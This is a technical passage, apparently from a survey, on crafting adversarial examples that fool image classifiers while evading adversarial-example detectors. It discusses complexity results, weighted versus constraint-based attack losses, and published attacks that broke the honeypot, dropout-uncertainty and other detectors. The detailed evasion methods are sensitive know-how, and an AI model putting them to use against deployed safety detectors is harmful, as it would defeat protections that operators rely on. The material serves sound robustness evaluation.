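The other way is to use the last row of the table. This toy classifier is linear, so its misclassified points also fill a half-plane. The attacker can minimise the detector score over those points and reach $(0.5,1)$, which is misclassified and well outside the disc. But if the classifier is a deep network, projecting onto the misclassified set is no easier than projecting onto the unflagged one.

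### Does the detector make the problem harder in theory?

The counting argument concerns gradient descent, and the number of nonlinear constraints might not matter for a different algorithm. Complexity theory compares the problems themselves by how the work needed in the worst case grows with problem size.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in the class are called NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

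In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) study the problem of deciding whether a network has an input that satisfies a given list of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. This problem covers attacks on ReLU classifiers. Guy Katz and colleagues had already argued that it is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the proof. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

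Their argument that the question is in NP also shows where the difficulty comes from. Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, giving zero. Once we know which units are active, the rest of the problem is linear, and linear programming can solve it efficiently. The list of active units therefore serves as the short proof. Finding the right list is hard because a network with $a$ units has up to $2^a$ possible lists.

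If the detector is also a ReLU network, the attacker can feed the same image to both networks and treat them as one larger network. An $\ell_\infty$ budget is a set of linear conditions on the pixels. The target label requires the target's logit to be at least as large as each of the others, and evasion requires one more output to be at most zero. These linear conditions must all hold together, as in Sälzer and Lange's question, so the combined problem is still in NP. It is also at least as hard as the original problem, which is the special case where the detector never flags anything. The attacker's question is therefore NP-complete with or without the detector.

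Wurm (2026) gives a more general reason in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. For networks like these, the complexity class depends on how "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. An attacker asks whether *there is* an image that meets certain conditions, and a detector only adds conditions.

Checking a network for a backdoor, by contrast, means asking whether some trigger, such as a small patch, makes the network give the attacker's label to every image carrying it. This question alternates between "some" and "every", and Wurm proves that a version with a limited set of patch values is complete for the next complexity class up. A defender designing a detector also faces an alternating question, since they need weights that work against every permitted image.

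These results hold for piecewise linear networks, but some detectors are not piecewise linear. Feature squeezing, for example, compares softmax probabilities, which involve exponentials. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that may contain smooth units such as the sigmoid, which also uses an exponential, in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. They showed that an algorithm that always gives the exact answer for such networks exists only if a question posed by the logician Alfred Tarski has a positive answer, and the question was still open when they wrote. A nonlinear detector could therefore matter in theory even where a ReLU detector doesn't. In practice the difference is probably small, because computing such a network's extreme outputs is NP-complete once a small error is allowed.

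Two problems in the same class can take very different amounts of time. If the detector adds 100 ReLU units, the number of possible activation lists grows by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Good solvers avoid checking most of them, but exact methods were slow even without a detector. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that an early exact solver could take a few hours to check one example on a network with only five input values and 300 hidden neurons.

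They also proved a limit relevant to the projection step. Unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the smallest successful change in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to within a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons. This factor is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. But this is a worst-case result, and on small networks where they could compute the exact answer, their fast method gave a guaranteed lower bound within a factor of two or three of it.

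The size of the image also matters. For a two-layer ReLU network with $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, simple enumeration takes roughly $n^d$ steps to determine whether the output is ever positive. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under a standard assumption, no method does fundamentally better in the worst case. With 100 neurons, two pixels give about 10,000 steps, but the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image give $10^{6144}$. The two-pixel example is therefore easy to solve by inspection, but it is a poor guide to how long an exact search would take on real images.

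None of this explains why detectors in particular are difficult to attack, because the problem was already hard without them. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU classifiers. Yet PGD defeats undefended classifiers, which is consistent with a worst-case result because only some networks need to be hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the hard cases persist under small random changes to every weight, but he explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

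### A smaller target or a harder search

Bryniarski and colleagues write that with two nonlinear constraints, "standard gradient descent techniques can not directly apply". This claim is about one method, and it leaves open whether joint solutions exist and whether an attacker could find them by using gradients differently. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a similar point in *Position* about training networks under constraints. They note that deep learning problems often lack the structure that projection needs, so they recommend gradient methods that work without it, such as adjusting the weight on each constraint during training.

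Bryniarski and colleagues' experiments show that joint solutions can be plentiful even where earlier attacks missed most of them. They attacked four published detectors within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. They list success rates of 13% or lower from the detectors' original evaluations. With the threshold set to a 5% false positive rate, the better of their attacks on each detector succeeded on 83% to 100% of images.

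An attack on a system with a detector can therefore fail because the detector removed the joint solutions, or because it left them in place but made them harder to find. The detector makes the system more robust only if it removes them.

In the two-pixel example, misclassified points fill 25% of the budget square and joint solutions fill about 4%, so the detector removes roughly five-sixths of the attacker's options. This does not protect the image, because an attacker who picked points in the square at random would find a joint solution after about 23 tries on average. The signed attack with perfect projection, however, never finds one.

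A detector can also make the search harder without removing any joint solutions. If it reports only "flagged" or "not flagged" instead of a score, the attacker loses the gradient of $g$. In one of Bryniarski and colleagues' tests, changing only the search made a large difference. Against Dense Layer Analysis, a detector that looks for unusual activations, one version of their attack succeeded on 37% of images and another on 83%, with the same budget and false positive rate.

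*KoALA* aims to remove the joint solutions. It proves that, under several assumptions and with a suitable threshold, the conditions for evading its two tests contradict each other, so no change of the given size could evade both, whatever search the attacker used. But the guarantee depends on those assumptions, and it limits changes to the image's embedding (the features a network computes from it) rather than to its pixels. Removing the joint solutions for most images is also hard, since Tramèr argues that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

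Most attackers avoid the projection by moving the detector into the objective alongside the classifier. This leaves the budget as the only constraint, so they can run ordinary PGD again. *USAD* tests its detector this way, with an attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball. All four final attacks in *GraphRectify* likewise add a term that pushes the detector to label the input clean.

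## What goes wrong when the two goals are added into one loss

Attackers who move the detector into the objective choose a number $\lambda \ge 0$ in advance and solve

$$\min_{x' \in S_\varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(f, x', t) + \lambda\, g(x').$$

This weighted loss requires only a gradient from the detector. Lowering the detector score by one unit counts as much as lowering the classifier loss by $\lambda$.

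The idea of adding the two goals into one loss is as old as the detectors. The 2017 attack by Metzen and colleagues has a parameter $\sigma$ that trades one goal off against the other. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) multiplies the classifier's term by $1-\sigma$ and the detector's by $\sigma$. This is equivalent to the weighted loss with $\lambda = \sigma/(1-\sigma)$, so $\sigma = 0.8$ corresponds to $\lambda = 4$. The attack on the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* gives each of the detector's two scores its own weight.

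Bryniarski and colleagues point out that early attackers used the same relaxation to find the smallest successful change, and that it has the same two weaknesses here. The attacker has to tune $\lambda$, and the method is theoretically justified only for convex functions.

### What convexity guarantees

Ramirez and colleagues prove the favourable case. Suppose that the classifier loss and the detector score are both convex, and that the attacker wants the lowest classifier loss among unflagged images. Suppose also that the best such image lies on the detector's boundary and away from the edge of the budget. Under mild conditions, the two gradients cancel there for some number $\lambda^* \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

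$$\nabla \mathcal{L} + \lambda^* \nabla g = 0.$$

If they did not cancel, the attacker could move slightly and lower the loss without raising the detector score. The left-hand side is also the gradient of the weighted loss with $\lambda = \lambda^*$, so this loss has zero gradient at the solution. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and a convex function is at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero. Minimising the weighted loss therefore works if the attacker uses $\lambda^*$.

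With deep networks, the flat point can be a local maximum or a saddle point rather than a minimum, in which case gradient descent moves away from it. The attacker also doesn't know $\lambda^*$, since it depends on the gradients at the image they are trying to find.

### Which values of λ can work

An attacker needs only a joint solution, not the lowest possible classifier loss. The question is therefore when the weighted loss is lower at a joint solution than at the images that fail.

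Let $\ell$ be a margin loss, so that an image has the target label exactly when $\ell \le 0$. Take a joint solution, an image whose loss $\ell^*$ and detector score $g^*$ are both at most zero, and compare it with two other images. Image A gets the target label but the detector flags it, so its score $g_A$ is above zero. Image B passes the detector but does not get the target label, so its loss $\ell_B$ is above zero.

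The joint solution beats A if $\ell^* + \lambda g^* < \ell_A + \lambda g_A$. Since $g_A$ is larger than $g^*$, this rearranges to a lower bound on $\lambda$. The comparison with B gives an upper bound if B's detector score is below $g^*$. (Otherwise B is worse on both counts and sets no limit.) Together,

$$\frac{\ell^* - \ell_A}{g_A - g^*} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{\ell_B - \ell^*}{g^* - g_B}.$$

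Below this range the attack ends on flagged images, and above it the attack ends on images without the target label.

Suppose the joint solution has $\ell^* = -1$ and $g^* = -1$, A has loss $-2$ and score $1$, and B has loss $1$ and score $-3$. The lower bound is $1/2$ and the upper bound is $2/2 = 1$, so $\lambda = 0.7$ works. Now suppose the classifier becomes more confident in A's wrong label, and A's loss falls to $-5$. The lower bound rises to $4/2 = 2$, which is above the upper bound, so no $\lambda$ works, even though the joint solution has not changed and A is as useless to the attacker as before.

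Any image within the budget could have a lower combined loss than a joint solution, so the true range of $\lambda$ can be much narrower than the range calculated from a single pair. But each joint solution has its own range, and the attacker needs $\lambda$ to fall into only one of them.

The weighted loss does well on the two-pixel image with the disc-shaped detector. Its minimum over the budget square is at a corner, and the corner $(0.5, 1)$ is a joint solution. The loss there is lower than at the flagged corner $(0.5, 0.5)$ when $\lambda$ is above 1, and lower than at the natural image $(1,1)$ when $\lambda$ is below about 4.83. With $\lambda = 2$, three signed steps of 0.2 from the natural image reach $(0.5, 1)$. PGD with exact projection onto the unflagged set never found a joint solution from the same start.

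### An example in which every λ fails

The range can also be empty for every joint solution. This example adapts one that Ramirez and colleagues took from *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021). The "image" is a single number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The classifier misclassifies it when $\cos x \le 0.8$, and the detector passes it when $\sin x \le 0.8$.

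| $x$ | $\cos x$ | $\sin x$ | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | correct | passes |
| $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$ | 0.707 | 0.707 | wrong | passes |
| $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$ | 0 | 1 | wrong | flags |

Every $x$ from about 0.644 to 0.927 is a joint solution. That is 18% of the whole interval, so an attacker guessing at random would need between five and six tries on average.

The weighted loss is $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$. (Subtracting the thresholds would shift it by a constant and leave its minimum in the same place.) Its second derivative, $-(\cos x + \lambda \sin x)$, is negative between the two ends whatever $\lambda$ is, so the curve is an arch and its minimum is at one of the ends. The loss is 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which the detector flags. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which the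 classifier classifies correctly, and if $\lambda$ is exactly 1, both ends are minima.

The bounds give the same answer for the point in the middle. To beat $\pi/2$, the point $\pi/4$ needs

$$\lambda > \frac{0.707 - 0}{1 - 0.707} \approx 2.41,$$

and to beat 0 it needs

$$\lambda < \frac{1 - 0.707}{0.707 - 0} \approx 0.41.$$

Gradient descent on the weighted loss fails even with the correct Lagrange multiplier. The lowest value of $\cos x$ that the detector allows is at $x = 0.927$, where the multiplier is $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$. With this $\lambda$, the loss has zero slope at $x = 0.927$, but that point is a maximum, so gradient descent moves away from it.

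Degrave and Korshunova explain the failure by plotting one loss against the other. As $x$ varies, the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ traces a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses means moving a straight line towards the origin and finding the last point where it touches the curve. Here, that point is always an end of the curve. Changing $\lambda$ tilts the line, but this can only switch the solution from one end to the other. If the curve bulged towards the origin instead, each tilt would give a different point, and tuning $\lambda$ would reach every compromise between the two losses.

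They add that real trade-off curves usually mix both shapes. A small change in $\lambda$ can then make the result jump from one part of the curve to another. Nobody can plot a real network's curve beforehand to see whether this will happen.

In this example, a search that starts at one side of the arch may pass through joint solutions on its way to an end. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the top of the arch is at 0.464, so gradient descent from $x = 0.5$ moves right, crosses the whole interval of joint solutions from 0.644 to 0.927, and ends at $\pi/2$. An attacker who takes steps shorter than 0.28 and tests every intermediate image will find a joint solution. Saving intermediate images is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can fail on a CIFAR-10 image, because a search over 3,072 values can go around the joint solutions, which a search in one dimension cannot do.

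### Perturbation waste

Both ends of the arch show what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. Write the two requirements as $c_1(x') \le 0$ and $c_2(x') \le 0$. An image has perturbation waste if, for some margin $\alpha > 0$,

$$c_1(x') < -\alpha < 0 \quad \text{but} \quad c_2(x') > 0,$$

or the same with the roles exchanged. One requirement holds with room to spare while the other still fails.

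At $x = 0$ the detector constraint has value $\sin 0 - 0.8 = -0.8$ and the classifier constraint has value $\cos 0 - 0.8 = 0.2$, so the input evades the detector but doesn't fool the classifier. The attacker could let the detector score rise by up to 0.8 without being caught, and would need only part of that to change the label. At $x = \pi/2$ the two values are swapped, so the input fools the classifier by more than it needs to, but the detector catches it.

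By this definition nearly every attack begins with perturbation waste, because a natural image usually passes the detector comfortably and has the right label. The waste does harm when it is still there at the end. The weighted loss encourages it because $\lambda g(x')$ keeps falling after $g(x')$ has passed zero. Going from $-0.5$ to $-0.8$ earns the same credit as going from $0.2$ to $-0.1$, though only the second changes the detector's decision. (Some attacks avoid this by penalising only violations.)

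### A λ that works at the end may fail at the start

The comparison so far has been between finished images, which assumes that the search always finds the minimum of the loss. But PGD has to reach that minimum from the natural image, so $\lambda$ has to suit the start of the run as well as the end, as Bryniarski and colleagues note. In the worst case, no single value suits both, and the attacker has to change $\lambda$ during the run.

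In the two-pixel example, the joint solution can have a lower weighted loss than the natural image even when gradient descent can't reach it from there. With $\lambda = 4$, which is inside the range from 1 to 4.83, the loss is $-0.8$ at the joint solution $(0.5, 1)$ and about $-0.63$ at the natural image $(1, 1)$. But the gradient at the natural image is about $(-0.83, -1.83)$, so a descent step raises both pixels, which are already at their maximum of 1. Clipping undoes each step, and the attack never leaves the natural image. The same happens for any $\lambda$ above about 2.83. The attacker could instead start with $\lambda = 2$ and raise it to 4 later.

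Common loss functions also shift the balance during a run, even when $\lambda$ is fixed. If the classifier's term is cross-entropy for a target label with probability $p_t$, its slope with respect to the target's logit has size $1 - p_t$. This size falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the target's probability rises from 1% to 99%. Other things being equal, the detector's term then has about a hundred times as much relative influence as it had at the start.

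### Gradients of different sizes and opposite directions

How much room a single step leaves for $\lambda$ can be worked out exactly. Let $u$ be the gradient of the classifier loss and $v$ the gradient of the detector score, and suppose they partly conflict, so that the cosine of the angle between them is $-\rho$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Let $r = \|u\|/\|v\|$ be the ratio of their lengths. A small step against $u + \lambda v$ lowers both functions only if

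$$\rho\, r \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{r}{\rho}.$$

| Cosine between gradients | Values of $\lambda$ that improve both | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $0.5r$ to $2r$ | 4 |
| −0.9 | $0.9r$ to $1.11r$ | 1.23 |
| −0.99 | $0.99r$ to $1.01r$ | 1.02 |
| −1 | none | – |

The ratio $r$ sets the window's position, and the angle sets its width. If $r$ doubles during the run, a $\lambda$ that was right at a cosine of −0.9 is far outside the window. Bryniarski and colleagues report that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, which is the case at the bottom of the table. Progress on one goal then undoes progress on the other. An attack can still succeed after some steps that make one function worse, especially early on, when the detector score has room to rise. But with a fixed $\lambda$, the attack can't use that room first and deal with the detector later.

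The size of $v$ is also partly arbitrary. If a defender multiplies the detector's score and threshold by 1,000, the detector flags the same images, but the attacker needs a $\lambda$ 1,000 times smaller. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives differences in scale as a reason for including a weight in its attack, and *A Few Large Shifts* normalises its detector's scores before sweeping over $\lambda$.

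Signed steps make an imbalance worse, because wherever the two terms' gradients have opposite signs, the larger one determines the whole step. Suppose that for some pixel value the classifier's gradient is 5 and the detector's is −1. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum is 4, so the pixel moves as it would if there were no detector. Raising $\lambda$ to 6 makes the sum −1, and the pixel then moves as if there were no classifier.

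*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) studied this problem in attacks on a classifier alone. The margin loss is a sum of two terms, the largest wrong logit and the negative of the correct one, and the gradient of one term can outweigh the gradient of the other. In the paper's toy example, the input starts at 0 and may move up to 2 in either direction, but only moving towards −2 changes the label. The correct logit's term has the steeper slope at 0, so the attack moves the input to +2, where the classifier is still right. An attack that followed only the other term would have succeeded.

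They found the same thing in real networks. On four defended CIFAR-10 models with strong imbalance, attacking only the largest wrong logit succeeded more often than attacking the full margin. They then built an attack that optimises one term at a time in its early steps and the whole margin in its later steps. It lowered the measured robustness of six out of 17 defences by more than 2% compared with the best single attack tried before.

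This is indirect evidence about detectors, and the effect is modest. But the imbalance could be worse with a detector, because a classifier loss and a detector score may have nothing in common, while the two terms of a margin loss come from the same network and have the same units. Bryniarski and colleagues cite the imbalance result as one reason to stop adding the classifier loss and detector score together.

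### Tuning λ against the honeypot defence

The honeypot defence provides a well-documented case of tuning $\lambda$ by hand. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) reported in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* that, with a trap for every label and a 5% false positive rate, their detector caught at least 94% of the images from each of six standard attacks. Those attacks took no account of the detector, so an adaptive attack was the harder test.

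Carlini began with the weighted loss because it is simple and makes problems easy to diagnose. His untargeted version maximised the cross-entropy on the true label minus $\lambda$ times the similarity between the image's activations and the trap's signature. He ran 100 gradient steps within the usual 8/255 limit and tuned $\lambda$ by hand, finding 5 too small and 10 too large. With $\lambda = 8$, the detector's AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

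The defence's designers had already tried an attack with the same formula, but it had failed. Carlini wrote that he could not explain the difference. A poor choice of $\lambda$ may be the cause, since he found both 5 and 10 unsuitable, and they differ only by a factor of two. But this is a guess, and an outsider could not distinguish it from a programming error or a badly chosen step size. Insufficient computing power seems less likely, since 100 steps is a modest number.

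The missing explanation matters more than the number 8 to anyone evaluating a defence, because two competent groups applied the same formula to the same detector and reached opposite conclusions. A designer who tries a few values of $\lambda$ and sees the attack fail cannot tell from this whether the detector is strong or the attack's two goals are badly balanced.

Carlini also thought that the attack with $\lambda = 8$ could be stronger, because it could still over-optimise one term at the expense of the other. He switched to an attack that alternates between the two goals, which lowered the AUC to the 0.02 already described. Shan and colleagues accept in their published paper that his attacks break the base version of the defence.

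### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues draw on these difficulties to argue that engineers training neural networks should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint and use a method built for constraints, instead of adding the requirement to the loss with a fixed weight. Their first reason, which the sine-cosine example supports, is that there may be no weight for which the weighted-loss problem has the same solution as the constrained one.

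Their second reason is the effort of tuning the weight. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights between 0 and 100, and none gave an average of 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, while the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% and made the classifier much less accurate. They concede that a finer search between those two weights might well have found a suitable value.

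They compared this with a method that adjusts the weight during the run. In the notation of an attack, it updates $\lambda$ after each step by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\, g(x')\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight grows while the detector flags the image and shrinks once the image passes. This method also had a setting to choose, but 15 of the same 20 values, used as $\eta$, reached the 70% target. Its accuracy there was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight of 2.15.

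The third reason is that a fixed weight turns a requirement into something the optimizer can trade off against the other goal. Changing the detector's threshold only adds a constant to $g$, and so to the weighted loss. With $\lambda$ fixed, the same image therefore minimizes the loss whether the defender tolerates 5% false positives or 50%. The attacker can respond to a stricter threshold only by guessing a new $\lambda$, whereas the adaptive rule uses the threshold at every step.

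Adaptive weights also have problems. On the sine-cosine example, the plain rule either circles the solution without settling or stops at an end. Degrave and Korshunova compare $\lambda$ to the stored energy of a swinging object, because it builds up while the requirement fails and is still large when the requirement starts to hold, so the search overshoots. They add a damping term that John Platt and Alan Barr proposed in 1988. With damping, Ramirez and colleagues reached $x = 0.927$ for a limit of 0.8 on $\sin x$, and $\lambda$ settled at the correct 1.33. Unlike the fixed weight of 1.33, damping acts like an extra quadratic penalty, which turns the top of the arch into a local minimum. Damping also adds another number to choose.

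### How often a tuned λ is enough

Defenders of the weighted loss can reply that these problems might not occur, and that a little tuning often works in practice. Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning may give an adequate result in training. Carlini's first attack is an example from the adversarial setting, since its result of 0.46 already made the detector useless by that measure.

Work in other fields offers some support for the weighted loss. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) addresses the same two requirements for software instead of images. It accepts that swapping objective and constraint no longer helps, and finds $\lambda$ by binary search. The resulting attacks got past both the malware classifier and its detector. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) reviews work on training image networks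 in which simple penalties gave better results than methods that adapt the penalty weights. But those penalties drop to zero once a requirement is met, which avoids the main cause of perturbation waste, so their success is little evidence for the weighted loss.

Choosing $\lambda$ is also easier for an attacker than for an engineer training a model. Ramirez and colleagues count a full training run for each loss weight tried, but an attack on one image may take 100 gradient steps. The attacker can try twenty values of $\lambda$ on each image and keep any result that passes both tests. This fails completely only if no value of $\lambda$ makes a joint solution reachable, as in the sine-cosine example, or if the search gets stuck every time. Nobody knows how often either happens with real detectors.

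Bryniarski and colleagues compare the success rates of their new attacks with the figures from each defence's original evaluation, not with a weighted loss using a freshly tuned $\lambda$. The large gaps show that the original evaluations were too weak, but not how much of the gap a careful sweep over $\lambda$ would have closed.

Recent detector papers increasingly test against more than one kind of attack. *GeoDetect* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that combine images and text, uses both a weighted loss and an attack that pursues one goal at a time. Anyone can confirm a joint solution by running the classifier and the detector on the image, whatever $\lambda$ the attacker chose, but if the weighted loss finds none, the result is hard to interpret without a second kind of attack.

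## Loss functions that encode both requirements exactly

The weighted loss can be lowest at an image that doesn't meet both requirements, because it keeps rewarding progress on a requirement that already holds. An attacker can avoid this by merging the two requirements into a function that is low exactly when both hold. Minimising that function within the budget leaves no nonlinear constraint, so the constraint swap works again, as it does for a classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector build one differentiable function that is lowest when the image fools the classifier and passes the detector, then run a strong iterative attack on it.

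### Counting only violations

Let $\ell$ be a margin loss, so that an image has the target label when $\ell \le 0$. The simplest merged function adds up the amounts by which each requirement fails:

$$V(x') = \max(\ell(x'),\,0) + \lambda \max(g(x'),\,0).$$

Neither term can be negative, so $V$ is zero only when both terms are zero, which means $x'$ has the target label and passes the detector. This is true for every positive $\lambda$. If any points within the budget meet both requirements, they are exactly the points that minimize $V$. Cross-entropy cannot replace $\ell$, because it stays above zero even when the target label is by far the most likely.

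Another option is the larger of the two values, $M(x') = \max(\ell(x'), g(x'))$, which is zero or less exactly at the joint solutions. Unlike the sum, it keeps decreasing inside the set of joint solutions, so its minimum meets both requirements with a margin if any point does.

Both functions solve the sine-cosine example, where the weighted loss failed for every $\lambda$. The requirements in that example were $\cos x - 0.8 \le 0$ for the classifier and $\sin x - 0.8 \le 0$ for the detector.

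| $x$ | Weighted loss, $\lambda = 1$ | Sum of violations, $\lambda = 1$ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.644 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$ | −0.186 | 0 | −0.093 |
| 0.927 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$ | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

To the left of 0.644, the sum of violations is $\cos x - 0.8$, which falls as $x$ grows. To the right of 0.927, it is $\lambda(\sin x - 0.8)$, which falls as $x$ shrinks. Gradient descent with small steps therefore moves towards the joint solutions from either side, and changing $\lambda$ only changes how fast it moves on the right. At the exact endpoints, the curve is flat, so the search needs a small push to start.

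Degrave and Korshunova's plot of one loss against the other shows why minimising the maximum of the two succeeds. Minimising the maximum moves an L-shaped corner towards the origin instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach the middle of a curve that bulges outward.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt methods like the violation sum from their criticism of fixed weights. They consider classical penalty methods, which penalise violations rather than the constraint functions themselves, a principled way to solve a constrained problem.

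In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used a violation sum against a detector by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, which flags an image if its activations in the last hidden layer are unlike those of training images with the same label. The detector's term in the loss fell to zero once the image looked more typical than half of the training images. Carlini and Wagner first found an ordinary adversarial example, then started from it to minimize the combined loss. Splitting the attack into two phases let them use a different constant in each for trading loss against distance. The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, though the changes were becoming noticeable. It was hardly needed on CIFAR-10, because the detector rated ordinary adversarial examples as more typical than the originals 80% of the time.

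The violation sum removes the incentive for perturbation waste, but $\lambda$ can still cause problems. While both requirements fail, the gradient equals that of the weighted loss, so a single step improves both only if $\lambda$ lies in the window worked out earlier. This is less of a problem for an attack that starts from a natural image, because the image usually passes the detector and the detector's term is zero at first.

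### A loss can be wrong even with a perfect optimiser

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive attack by their designers. They found that several attacks used a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so an attack could fail even when the optimiser found the best possible value. They call such losses inconsistent.

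One of the defences, by Xuwang Yin and colleagues, has a separate detector for each class, where a high score means "natural". The classifier first chooses a label, and the system rejects the image if that label's detector gives it a low score. The designers' attack first forced a wrong label and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. But only the chosen label's detector affects whether the image is rejected. If the classifier's answer is "cat", raising the "dog" detector's score doesn't help the attacker and uses up part of the perturbation budget.

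Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class in advance. Their loss pushed the classifier towards that class until the class led by a small margin, and then raised the score of the detector for that class. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, the system's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

### A classifier with an extra class

A merged function can also be a new classifier. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had built a defence this way, retraining a network with one additional class for adversarial images. An ordinary targeted attack on the retrained network already encodes both requirements, because reaching the target class means avoiding the adversarial class as well as the others. When Carlini and Wagner tried such an attack on MNIST, it succeeded every time.

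They then built the same structure for detectors that are separate networks. Let $Z_F$ be the classifier's logits for $N$ classes, and let $Z_D$ be the detector's logit, positive when it flags the image. The combined function has $N+1$ outputs:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 2 and 1. If $Z_D = 0.4$, the extra class scores $1.4 \times 5 = 7$ and wins. If $Z_D = -0.4$, it scores 3, and the first class wins. So $G$ returns one of the classifier's own labels only when the detector does not flag the image. An attacker can therefore treat $G$ as a single network and target class $t$.

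The margin loss on $G$ turns out to be a version of the larger-of-two function. Write $\ell$ for the margin loss on the classifier alone and $Z_{\max}$ for its largest logit. Then

$$\max_{i \ne t} G_i - G_t = \max\big(\ell,\; Z_D Z_{\max} + \max(\ell, 0)\big).$$

If the target does not have the largest logit, $\ell$ is positive and so is the whole expression. When it does, the expression becomes $\max(\ell, Z_D Z_{\max})$, which is zero or less exactly when $Z_D \le 0$.

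That last step requires $Z_{\max}$ to be positive, a condition that Carlini and Wagner do not mention. If the largest logit is −2 and the detector flags the image with $Z_D = 0.5$, the extra class scores $1.5 \times (-2) = -3$, which is below the largest logit, so $G$ treats the flagged image as a success. With $Z_D = -0.5$, the extra class scores −1, which is above the largest logit, so $G$ rejects an image that the detector would pass. Ordinary training does not force the largest logit to be positive, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attacker can therefore shift all the logits upwards, or can define the extra class's score as $Z_{\max} + Z_D$, which works whether $Z_{\max}$ is positive or negative.

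Carlini and Wagner multiplied because they wanted $G$ to be mostly linear, so that a single constant $c$ could balance it against distance throughout the search.

The function worked well against detectors that were neural networks. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish natural images from attacked ones, and on MNIST it caught 98% of attacks not designed to evade it. The attack on $G$ succeeded on every image. It also completely defeated the detector of Metzen and colleagues, and the altered CIFAR-10 images looked the same as the originals.

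### When the detector's scale varies too much

The same construction failed against a second detector by Feinman and colleagues. This one runs the classifier many times on the same image, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, a technique called dropout. It flags the image if the answers vary too much. With $F_r$ as the list of probabilities from run $r$, the uncertainty over $L$ runs is

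$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2,$$

which is the variance of the probabilities, added up over the classes. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. They put $U(x) - \tau$ in the place of $Z_D$, where $\tau$ is the detector's threshold, and attacked the resulting $G$. The logic is as sound as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

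They traced the failure to the fact that $U$ depends on probabilities instead of logits, so its size varies too much for any constant $c$ to work. For example, if 24 of the 30 runs assign the target class a probability near 1 and the other six do the same for one other class, $U$ is about $1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.32$, far above the threshold of 0.02 they had used on MNIST. But softmax is nearly flat in every run, so the gradient of $U$ is too small to guide the attack.

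Their next attack abandoned $G$. They drew $K$ random sets of switched-off neurons and kept them fixed, which gave $K$ ordinary networks, and added up the margin losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

In the example above, each of the six dissenting networks now contributes a difference of logits to the loss, and this difference has a useful gradient however certain the network is. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

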